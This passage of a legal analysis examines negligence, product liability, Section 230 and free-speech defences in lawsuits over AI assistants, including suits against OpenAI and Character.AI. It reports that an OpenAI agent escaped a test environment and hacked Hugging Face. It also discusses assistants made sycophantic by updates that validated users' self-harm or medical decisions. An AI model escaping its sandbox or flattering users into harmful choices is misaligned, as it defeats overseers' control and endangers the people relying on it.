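The parents also allege that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of tests. They read its later documentation for GPT-5 as suggesting that the company had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100 percent by that method in a category on self-harm instructions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. Adam's conversations were long, so if the parents are right, the tests did not cover the harmful behavior. The lower score appeared in a document from August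 2025, so the parents would still need to show that a careful developer would have tested long conversations in May 2024.

The other allegations concern instructions on self-harm. Edelson PC describes OpenAI's 2022 guidelines as requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with its first Model Spec. Under the Spec, the assistant should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not change the subject or leave the conversation. On February 12, 2025, nine months after the launch, OpenAI moved self-harm from the Spec's list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The new version still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm.

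Of these events, the February revision is the clearest example of a behavior change to a released assistant. The parents allege that OpenAI weakened the protections on purpose, to keep users engaged, and knew the remaining safeguards were unreliable. Their main claim is not that OpenAI forgot to test the change, so a jury could accept their allegations and find OpenAI negligent without deciding whether it should have run another test.

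The parents would also have to prove the timing, because a new version of the Model Spec does not by itself change a model's replies. Edelson PC alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. To connect that rise to the revision, the parents would have to show when OpenAI put the new policy into effect in ChatGPT and that the assistant then answered him differently. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

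The wording of the negligence counts could matter too. A California appeals court held in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find the maker negligent in designing it. Ramakrishnan cites the case as a warning that design questions can dominate a negligence claim. If the *Raine* jury focuses on GPT-4o's design, it may say little about the week of testing.

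*Raine* is now part of the coordinated group of suits in San Francisco, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. The plaintiffs in seven of the original cases asked for coordination and OpenAI supported them, while the Raines and the plaintiff in a murder-suicide case objected. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), and paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge was assigned. The lawyers seeking coordination had pointed out that appeal courts had said very little about harm from chatbots, and that separate judges might reach conflicting decisions.

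As of early December 2026, no known ruling in the coordinated cases has decided whether the negligence claims are legally sufficient, and no trial date is known. Elsewhere, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed in 2025, and the parties later settled.

### The state suits

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they bring their claims about ChatGPT's safety under state consumer protection laws and accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI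 replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

State officials can often bring consumer protection claims without proving that a particular person was injured. If a company misled consumers about safety, officials can therefore challenge it over an untested change even when a negligence plaintiff could not. A win would show that OpenAI's statements were deceptive and might make internal testing records public. Injured users could then use those records in negligence suits.

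Iowa's separate count concerns the testing of autonomous agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in August, accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits also cite the incident. The states are objecting to a dangerous test, whereas a suit over an untested change would allege a failure to test.

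The incident does support one of Ramakrishnan's arguments. OpenAI had not sold or released the agent to anyone, so product liability law would be hard to apply to the harm. Negligence law covers careless testing as well as careless release, but its limits on recovering purely financial losses might still apply to a victim that had only spent money investigating and securing its systems.

Two other states have used language closer to that of negligence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, two of them for negligence (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). California sued on November 16, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). These are allegations, and no court is known to have decided any of the state suits.

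### The social media cases

The nearest comparison that has reached a jury comes from California's lawsuits over social media and children's mental health. Like AI developers, social media companies keep changing their services, which respond differently to each user. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on demurrers by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, dismissing the young users' product liability claims but letting their main negligence claim continue. She rejected the product liability claims because the platforms were not tangible products and each user experienced them differently. She found that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post, barred the negligence claim at that stage, because the plaintiffs blamed features the companies had designed.

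The ruling is close to what Ramakrishnan would predict. The product claims depended on whether software is a product, which is disputed, while the negligence claim required only that the harm was foreseeable and that the company's conduct contributed to it. But this was one trial judge's ruling on the pleadings, and other courts have been more willing to treat software as a product.

In March 2026, in the first of these cases to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman known in court as K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Much of her claim concerned depression and other psychological harm, so the limits on claims for emotional injury may be less of an obstacle in California than Ramakrishnan's general account suggests. The jurors considered how the companies had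 designed and run their platforms over several years. In a suit over an edit to a system prompt, jurors might instead have to decide whether a test would have changed that one update.

California courts have been stricter with plaintiffs who were harmed less directly. A state appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school that had to hire more counselors after an assistant's update upset its pupils would probably have the same difficulty bringing a claim.

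More trials of individual teenagers' claims are due. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. That evidence could give jurors another explanation for a teenager's distress, even if they thought the companies were careless.

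## The case that a missed test is not negligence

A company can admit that it skipped a test and still deny that it was negligent. It can argue that every language model makes mistakes, that a failure to test is not a legal wrong by itself, that the company could not have foreseen the harm, or that the law protects what an assistant writes. A court that accepts one of these arguments may not have to decide whether the testing was adequate.

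### Errors that everyone expects

Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. OpenAI won in May 2025, and the judge's reasons for rejecting that argument could help other developers.

The dispute began when a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. As the lawyer Yaron Dori explains, it had also warned Riehl that it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he was sure it had done so again.

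The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the order on negligence. No defamation case that Walters cited made a publisher negligent merely for knowing that it can err. Under Walters's rule, the judge wrote, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake, however careful it was, which would be strict liability.

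Walters also lost for lack of evidence. He had to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and that OpenAI had fallen short of them, but he offered nothing on either point. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce such errors and warn users about them "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this.

A developer could use the same reasoning to defend an untested change. Any update may fix some bad answers and introduce others, and no amount of testing will find every new one. A plaintiff who proves only that the developer knew its updates could cause bad behavior has proved little more than Walters did.

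But most plaintiffs harmed by an untested change would have a narrower complaint. Walters objected to the release of a product that nobody knew how to make error-free, so OpenAI could have satisfied him only by withdrawing it. The woman with epilepsy can name a precaution that would have kept the assistant available. The company could have tested the new system prompt in some conversations about medicine, or kept the old one until someone had done so.

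The objection about strict liability is also especially strong in defamation law. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars states from imposing liability for defamation without some fault. No such general rule applies to bodily injury, and makers of defective products have faced strict liability for decades. A plaintiff who pleads negligence must still prove carelessness, but a court in an injury case could not dismiss strict liability as quickly as the judge in *Walters* did.

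OpenAI's unrebutted evidence concerned its work on false statements in general. Such evidence may show a jury that a company takes safety seriously, but it doesn't establish that anyone checked a particular change. For example, none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve its April 2025 update tracked sycophancy. A plaintiff harmed by that update would also have the evidence of industry practice that Walters lacked, since Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

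Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. As the largest company in the field, OpenAI more or less sets the standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. To show that the whole industry is lax, a plaintiff will usually need an expert to explain what a better company would have done.

The weight the judge gave to warnings may not carry over either. Riehl was wary and checked the answer he got, while the woman with epilepsy believed hers. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes prepares people for a wrong date or an invented court case, but it is much less useful to someone whose assistant has recently begun agreeing with everything. (Whether contract terms can limit the company's liability is a separate question.) *Walters* is also a trial court's decision, so judges elsewhere can adopt its reasoning or ignore it.

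### Failure to test as a separate wrong

In some states, a developer can make the more technical argument that even a careless failure to test does not give an injured person a separate claim. The California Court of Appeal took this position in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1999), a case about breast implants.

Mildred Valentine received silicone implants in 1975 and later blamed them for her lupus, an autoimmune disease. The first of two juries rejected her strict liability claims, including one that the manufacturer had failed to warn of dangers, but could not agree on whether negligence had caused her illness. The second jury found no negligence in the design or manufacture of the implants. It voted nine to three that the manufacturer had been negligent in testing or inspecting them, but split eight to four on whether this had harmed her, one vote short of the nine needed. The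 trial judge entered judgment for the manufacturer, and the appeal court upheld it.

Reardon reasoned that manufacturers test products to find dangers they can then remove or warn about, so a missing test does no damage if the design, manufacture and warnings are all adequate. He quoted a federal judge in Minnesota, who wrote in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989) that "a breach of the duty to test cannot by itself cause any injury."

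The logic is sound, within limits. If the company in the epilepsy case had never tested its new sentence but the assistant had kept giving sensible answers about medicine, the omission would have hurt nobody. The bad answer causes the injury, and the missing test only explains why the company did not prevent it.

Valentine's lawyers also argued that long-term testing would have produced knowledge that nobody in the scientific community had at the time. Reardon refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done." A developer that released an untested update could likewise argue that it could not have learned from published research how its assistant would behave after an edit made that morning. California trial courts must generally follow published appeal decisions like this one, so the decision matters to the coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco.

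The usual reply is that a seller cannot plead ignorance of a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. *Valentine* also contains support for this reply. Reardon cited the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. Under its section 396, someone who fails in a duty to inspect a product is liable for physical harm if the inspection would have revealed the danger in time to correct it or give a warning. He also treated the manufacturer as knowing about substantial dangers it should have known about.

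*Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) is the best-known example of this approach. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for decades and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. It held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products in proportion to the danger. The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court considered what a careful manufacturer would have found out, as courts often do in negligence cases.

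*Valentine* and *Borel* conflict less than they seem to. Under both, the woman with epilepsy should claim that the company carelessly instructed its assistant to support whatever users decide, or failed to warn her that the assistant would do so. She can then use the missing test to prove what the company should have known. If she adds a separate count for negligent testing, a California judge may strike it, but she would lose little as long as the other counts remained.

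Her facts are also better than Valentine's, because running twenty test conversations about epilepsy medicine would take an afternoon, while finding a slow disease caused by an implant could take years of research. By the second trial, more than 30 controlled studies had found no statistically significant risk of such disease.

*Valentine* would hurt her case more if the jury found the assistant's design and warnings acceptable, because she would then lose even if the jury also found that the company had tested carelessly. A jury could easily reach both findings where an assistant gives one terrible answer among millions of good ones, since jurors may think the company was careless and still hesitate to call the whole design unsafe.

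The California Supreme Court decided a related question in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* on August 3, 2026. In an opinion by Justice Groban (2026), it ruled against patients who had taken an HIV drug called TDF and alleged kidney, bone and tooth injuries. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, but claimed that Gilead had negligently delayed a second drug, TAF, which they said was equally effective and safer. A lower appeal court had allowed the claim under California's general duty to take reasonable care.

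Groban wrote that decades of precedent had limited a manufacturer's duty to designing, making and marketing products free from defects. The court did not settle whether that limit is absolute. It held that even if a broader duty existed, an exception should apply here, because any harm from the delay depended on uncertain trial results and on decisions by others, such as the Food and Drug Administration. A duty to pursue TAF would have required the company to run long and expensive clinical trials.

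AI developers will probably cite *Gilead* against anyone who says they should have built a safer model sooner. The case is less useful for defending an untested change, because the user is claiming that the changed assistant was itself dangerous. The safer alternative may be the version running the day before, which needs no clinical trial or regulator's approval.

Both California decisions also concern manufacturers of physical products, so relying on them can conflict with another defense. AI companies often want to deny that an assistant is a product, since that may defeat strict liability. If they succeed, they will find it harder to invoke a rule that limits a product manufacturer's duty to avoiding defects. In the social media cases, for example, Judge Kuhl dismissed the product claims but allowed the general negligence claim to proceed.

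### Uses that a developer could not foresee

A company owes no duty to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not foresee. Because people use assistants for almost everything, a developer can argue that it had no reason to think of the particular use that led to an injury. This argument received some support in England in July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a legal statement on AI. The taskforce is backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

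The statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not legally binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. It may still influence judges, because courts and lawyers have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to the solicitor Tom Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

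The taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence law to AI, but expects the duty of care to vary along the supply chain. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarizes the taskforce's main example, a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. A company that built the tool's underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of that model.

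If "insufficiently tested" is read literally, a developer would benefit from not testing. The taskforce more plausibly meant a hospital or software company that uses a general model for a specialized purpose without checking that it works. That reading helps OpenAI or xAI little when they change their own assistants, because each built the model, runs the application and decides what to test before an update.

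The taskforce also thinks that application developers may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if they have released updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman call this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage companies from fixing dangerous software. They find some authority for it in *Tulip Trading v. Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal held it arguable that developers who controlled and updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the cryptocurrency's owners. They also doubt that companies would stop issuing updates, because leaving a known danger unfixed makes both an injury and a finding of carelessness more likely.

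Some harmful updates will have nothing to do with safety. Adding a sentence to make an assistant warmer does not address a risk, so it would not create a duty under the taskforce's reasoning. But a company that had been releasing safety fixes for a year might already owe users a duty when it added the sentence. An English claimant could cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update and its promise of new tests as evidence that the company had taken responsibility for how ChatGPT behaves toward users.

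American defendants have a weaker argument that physical harm to their own users was unforeseeable, because people obviously ask assistants about their health. A company that told an assistant to endorse users' decisions without considering illness is unlikely to get much sympathy. Its argument is stronger if the use was strange or the user hurt someone else.

### When users attack other people

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information relevant to the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). According to CyberScoop, the family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, alleges that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety. A wounded bystander filed her own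 suit in July. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) concerns OpenAI's role in "designing, promoting, and releasing ChatGPT."

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it did not know of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. American law generally does not require people to protect others from a third person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator. A duty to report dangerous users would also mean watching hundreds of millions of private conversations and deciding which ones to pass to the police.

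OpenAI has made a similar argument about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the shooter killed eight people before dying by suicide. The company had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after conversations about gun violence, and employees had discussed calling the police but decided against it. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which became public in less redacted form on December 7. In the motion, OpenAI denies that it has the special duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient threatens a specific person.

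These arguments are strong against a claim that OpenAI should have reported someone, but they don't apply to a claim that it carelessly released an assistant that helps people plan attacks, because that claim is about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence without knowing about a particular gunman, and its 2025 safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with malicious users, show that it did. If a change made an assistant more willing to help such people and nobody checked, the company would have created part of the danger. It could still argue that the crime broke the chain of causation.

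English law may protect developers more here. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage. A developer can also change its system for every user overnight, whereas a knife manufacturer cannot alter the knives it has already sold.

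The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that a ChatGPT update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to obtain. OpenAI replies that the shooter complained about the new version after receiving several safety messages, threatened to switch to another assistant, and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less. It also counts more than 1,800 refusals over the whole period and more than 500 suggestions to seek professional help. If OpenAI is right, the update made ChatGPT more cautious and could hardly be the careless act behind the attack. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the old version refused requests that the new one answered.

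The Florida plaintiffs can't blame the sycophantic update of late April 2025, because OpenAI began releasing it a week after the shooting. The late-March update, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, was already in use, but the plaintiffs would have to show that it changed the answers the gunman received.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owed a duty of care in either group of shooting cases. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Corley has ruled that most of the chat excerpts in the complaints can be public, but that ruling does not decide whether the complaints describe a legal wrong. A federal judge has sent the state of Florida's separate suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

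### Free speech

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech and limits the damages state courts can award for it. A company can therefore argue that an assistant's answer is protected speech even if it is foolish, offensive or harmful. FIRE, a free speech organization, says in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that it works on cases where civil liability, as well as regulation, threatens First Amendment rights. A company that fears lawsuits may make its assistant refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or politics at all, which would make the assistant less useful to everyone.

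Character Technologies used this defense in *Garcia*. Its lawyers compared the suit to earlier, unsuccessful ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference," Courthouse News reported. Early in the case, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review the question.

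In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer says she thinks the judge's opinion is flawed. She argues that Florida of course could not ban ChatGPT from criticizing the state's governor. If that is right, ChatGPT's output must have some constitutional protection, either as the company's speech or through users' right to receive it.

An older case about a book shows how far that protection could reach. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable and had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. If an assistant is like the encyclopedia, the user in Ramakrishnan's mushroom example and the woman with epilepsy would both have difficulty suing.

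Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over how the company released its assistant. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow in the Florida litigation argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) gives her some support. In that case, a radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a traveling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although it had only broadcast words. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK taskforce similarly suggests that courts dealing with a chatbot's false statements should look at careless decisions in "design, testing and deployment" rather than the output itself.

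This reply works best when the missing precaution doesn't involve opinions. A rule that employees may not bypass the company's own review process, or that a change should reach a few users before everyone, doesn't restrict any message. A duty to test for sycophancy is harder to separate from speech, because someone has to decide which answers are too flattering, and a jury would review that decision.

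The defense should therefore be stronger for some changes than for others. If xAI deliberately told Grok to take a side on South African politics, the instruction would resemble a newspaper's choice of editorial line. A court would have much more reason to allow a suit over unintended advice to one patient about her own medicine. A company that calls an answer a bug also weakens its claim that the answer expressed its views, though its users would still have an interest in receiving information.

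### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, provides a different defense. It bars courts from treating a provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a dangerous recipe on a website, an injured reader can usually sue the user but not the website.

The defense is hard to apply to assistants because the model composes the answer. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. No other person wrote the congratulations to the woman with epilepsy, and the company's own instruction encouraged them, although a developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's text and responds to the user's request. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023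 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court did not decide the point.

A Section 230 defense is more plausible when an assistant repeats someone else's material. Grok, for example, receives posts from X and can quote them. If it quoted a user's false medical claim word for word, xAI could argue that an injured reader was really suing over the post. The defense would be weaker for July 2025, when restored instructions led Grok to join hateful threads in its own words.

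Even when other people supplied the information, a plaintiff can try to base the claim on what the company built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car traveling at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because the parents were treating Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher. A claim that a company released a prompt edit without first running the assistant fits this reasoning fairly well. It fits less well if a test could only have screened out other people's posts, because courts have often treated choosing which posts to remove as part of publishing.

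## The case for treating a changed assistant as a defective product

In *Lemmon*, the parents got around Section 230 by suing Snap as the designer of a product. Many of the families suing OpenAI make a similar claim, for strict product liability. They have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

This approach would help the woman with epilepsy because she could focus on how the assistant behaved, without having to find out how the company had tested the change. The usual argument for strict liability is that the company chose the design, profits from it and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers, while she could not inspect or refuse the change.

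Several scholars favor applying product liability law to AI. Ramakrishnan cites Catherine Sharkey, who has proposed a product liability framework and discusses AI in medical devices, and Nina Brown, who would apply product liability to defamation by chatbots. The European Union has applied product liability to AI by statute, and in the United States the proposed AI LEAD Act would classify some AI systems as products.

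### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which courts usually decide by comparing it with a safer design the company could have used. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) allows plaintiffs in that state to use either test.

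According to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a law firm's guide for defendants, plaintiffs rely on both tests and often complain of sycophancy. They allege that companies train models to prolong conversations by affirming what users write, so a model may validate suicidal thoughts when it should challenge them or end the conversation.

Suppose an update makes an assistant more sycophantic, and it encourages the woman with epilepsy to stop taking her tablets. She has a good case under the consumer-expectations test, because few people expect a commercial assistant to do that. If the assistant told her to see her doctor when she asked a month earlier, and nobody told her it had changed since, she had even more reason to expect sensible advice.

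The company would reply that everyone knows assistants make mistakes. It could also cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors can judge a product's minimum safety from everyday experience. Most jurors wouldn't know how a language model balances warmth against accuracy, but they could read her conversation and decide whether it was acceptable without knowing that. They would find it harder to judge milder flattery, such as ChatGPT's praise of the soggy cereal cafe.

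In principle, the risk-utility test requires some arithmetic. Suppose 5,000 users a week mention a plan to stop a treatment. The old version encouraged 1 percent of them, or 50 people, and the new one encourages 20 percent, or 1,000 people. If one in 50 of those encouraged stops treatment as a result and suffers an injury, the old version injures about one person a week and the new one about 20. Jurors would weigh the 19 extra injuries against whatever other users gained from a warmer assistant. They would also consider whether the company could have kept most of the warmth while avoiding most of the injuries, perhaps by instructing the assistant not to endorse medical decisions.

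### How close this comes to negligence

Jurors in a negligence case consider much the same things, because they decide whether a precaution was worth its cost given the risk. The main difference is that they judge the company's conduct rather than the product. A company that tested its assistant in hundreds of conversations about health and still missed the problem might have taken reasonable care, but the assistant's design could still be defective.

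The burden of proof can also differ. Under *Barker*, once a plaintiff proves that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps someone suing over an assistant, since the company has the usage data and may be the only one able to estimate the benefits or the risks.

In other states, a product defect claim is closer to a negligence claim. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later summary of American law, which requires a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. To show that the risk was foreseeable, she may have to prove what a reasonable company would have learned by testing, as she would in a negligence case.

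A product claim also has some of the same limits on compensation. In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had designed its platform to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Arnold & Porter. People who suffer distress or lose money because of a sycophantic assistant, but are not physically hurt, may therefore gain little from a product claim in New York.

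A plaintiff could sometimes allege a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the product's intended design. Liability for these defects is stricter because a manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. The July 2025 change to Grok's code is a possible example, since xAI wrote that the update had mistakenly restored abandoned instructions. xAI could answer that a manufacturing defect usually affects a few copies of a sound product, while everyone who tagged Grok that day got the same code. No court is known to have decided whether a software bug in an assistant is a manufacturing defect.

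### The previous version as a safer design

Arnold & Porter expect design claims against AI companies to depend on evidence of feasible alternatives. In a case about a car or a ladder, the plaintiff often pays an engineer to devise a safer version and show that it would have worked. Someone injured by an update can instead point to the version the company ran the day before. The company has already built it, knows what it costs to run and has seen how millions of people used it.

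Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that ordinary software does what a person programmed it to do, whereas nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. An expert may therefore struggle to say which part of a model needed a different design, a problem that the National Law Review raises. If the company has kept the previous version, however, the expert can send both versions the same messages about epilepsy and compare the answers, even if nobody can explain the difference.

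The previous version is not always safer overall. It may be worse at recognizing a user in crisis, for example, or have a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive considered even the version the company restored in April 2025 too sycophantic. A plaintiff might instead propose the new version without the harmful part. If that part was one sentence in a system prompt, it is easy to remove. If it was a reward signal, someone would have to retrain the model to find out how it behaves without that signal.

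### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is an early and influential ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it within a couple of months and grew especially attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after that chatbot urged him to "come home." Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

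On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, which required her to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to continue, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Florida's highest court has adopted strict product liability from the Restatement (Second), which does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. Conway found some support for Garcia in a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product. That suit alleged that the app had distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

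Conway took a middle position, treating Character.AI as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide, which are content. She had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. She left open which harms come from the design and which from the words, but Arnold & Porter understate the ruling when they describe the product question as still open.

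Sycophancy is hard to classify in this way. A company can cause it with a prompt or a reward signal, which looks like design, but users encounter it only in the words of an answer. Conway counted the stuttering as design even though it also consists of words on a screen, which helps plaintiffs. The woman with epilepsy's strongest claim would therefore be that the company gave its assistant a general disposition to approve of users' decisions. If she complained only that it gave her bad medical advice, her claim would look more like the one against the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*.

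Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page about the case by the free speech group FIRE, criticizes her analysis as cursory. If an appeals court sided with the company on this point, the First Amendment could bar many product claims as well as negligence claims.

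Conway's ruling on negligence is just as relevant to untested changes. Garcia cited no authority for basing a duty on the company's control over the app and its alleged targeting of minors, and she conceded that it had no physical custody of her son. But under Florida law, a company also owes a duty when it creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control that risk. Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty, because the company had released the app to the public knowing of its dangers. A company that changes an assistant on its own servers has at least as much control.

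She also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model had begun at Google and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. A developer could be sued on the same theory if it changed a model that another company had built into an assistant.

In July 2025 Conway declined to certify her ruling for an immediate appeal. The parties had settled by early February 2026, before she considered whether the app was defective. *Garcia* therefore shows only that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss in one federal court.

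### Product or service in state courts

Product liability is state law, and a federal judge who applies it has to predict what the state's highest court would decide. State judges are free to disagree with that prediction. No state supreme court is known to have decided whether an AI assistant is a product.

Existing definitions could support treating an AI assistant as either a product or a service. Under the Restatement (Third), a product is tangible personal property distributed commercially, but other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. An assistant resembles a mass-produced good because millions of people get the same version, but it also resembles a service because it runs on the company's computers and answers each person differently.

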